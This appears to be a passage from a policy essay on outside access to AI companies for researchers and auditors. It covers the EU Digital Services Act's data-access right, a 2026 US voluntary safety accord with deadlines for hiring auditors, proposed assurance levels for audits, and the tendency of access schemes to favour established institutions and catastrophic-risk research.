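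Evaluators can be as short of time as they are of access. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. At the other end of the range, Charnock and colleagues describe assessments of more than 20 working days, which give evaluators time to design new tests and repeat doubtful ones.

Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to meeting the needs of social scientists. It gives researchers a right to request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, which include effects on elections, fundamental rights and the well-being of minors. Harrington and Vermeulen thought the right could cover AI products that Microsoft, Google and Meta had built into services already under the Act. Two campaigning research groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI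 Forensics, tested this idea by asking Microsoft for data, including data on public use of its Copilot chatbot.

ChatGPT is a harder case because it is not a feature of an older platform. The Act's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. ChatGPT almost certainly has enough users, but the Commission can designate only an online platform, which spreads its users' content to the public, or a search engine. Private conversations with a chatbot fit the definition of a platform poorly. ChatGPT's web search is closer to a search engine, but a designation that covered only searches might leave out conversations about suicide or delusions, which researchers on distress most need. The Act therefore guarantees these researchers nothing from ChatGPT unless a designation also covers ordinary conversations.

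The right also depends on who requests access. The Act's definition of a research organisation covers universities, research institutes and other non-profit or public-interest bodies whose main purpose is research. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that this definition may exclude groups that also campaign, as many people who study social harms do.

### The American accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six companies signed a voluntary accord with US President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). On 3 December the White House added dates: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia,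 OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the same day.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments do not set a date by which the auditors must finish. The published list of dates also does not specify any access for them to weights, internal documents or users' conversations. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, a month before it has the standards that the auditor might be expected to check. This supports Cotra's complaint that talk of auditing has run ahead of anything an auditor could verify.

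Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that would make such promises easier to compare. At AI Assurance Level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At Level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements. They want the leading developers to reach this level soon. Nobody can yet perform a Level 3 or Level 4 audit. Level 4 would rule out significant deception by the company.

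The proposal would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and it calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several people behind it work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR, and might gain from a larger market for audits. Their call for safeguards against biased auditors is more convincing because the safeguards would restrict their own employers.

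### Who gets chosen, and to study what

Apart from a safe harbour, every arrangement here requires someone to choose the researchers or decide who counts as one. The criteria are usually reasonable individually. A company wants visitors it can trust with secrets, and a legislator wants to keep out businesses posing as academics. But together the criteria favour established institutions, as Meta's screening of applicants for OPT-175B did. Most small charities that work with people in crisis would have little chance of entering a secure room, as would the LGBTQ adults who told Felkner and colleagues which stereotypes had hurt them.

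Most of the detailed schemes are also designed for studying catastrophic risks. Charnock and colleagues wrote about tests of dangerous abilities, METR reviewed the danger of models with unintended aims and of automated AI research, and Bucknall and Trager started from the needs of safety researchers. A defensible reason for this emphasis is that testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon may require a version without safeguards, which a company cannot give to everyone. But researchers can often measure bias with an ordinary account.

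That reason doesn't apply to research on users. Users' conversations about suicide are at least as sensitive as a model's design, and outsiders cannot get representative records of them by opening an account.

Brundage and colleagues want broader audits, which would cover addiction to AI and AI that helps users harm themselves, as well as misuse, faulty behaviour and stolen data. An auditor with that remit could inspect OpenAI's system for detecting distress and ask what the company did with the results. Brundage and colleagues do not list prejudice separately, though an auditor could treat it as faulty behaviour. Under the American accord, each company can apparently use its contract with the auditor it hires to settle whether the audit covers prejudice.
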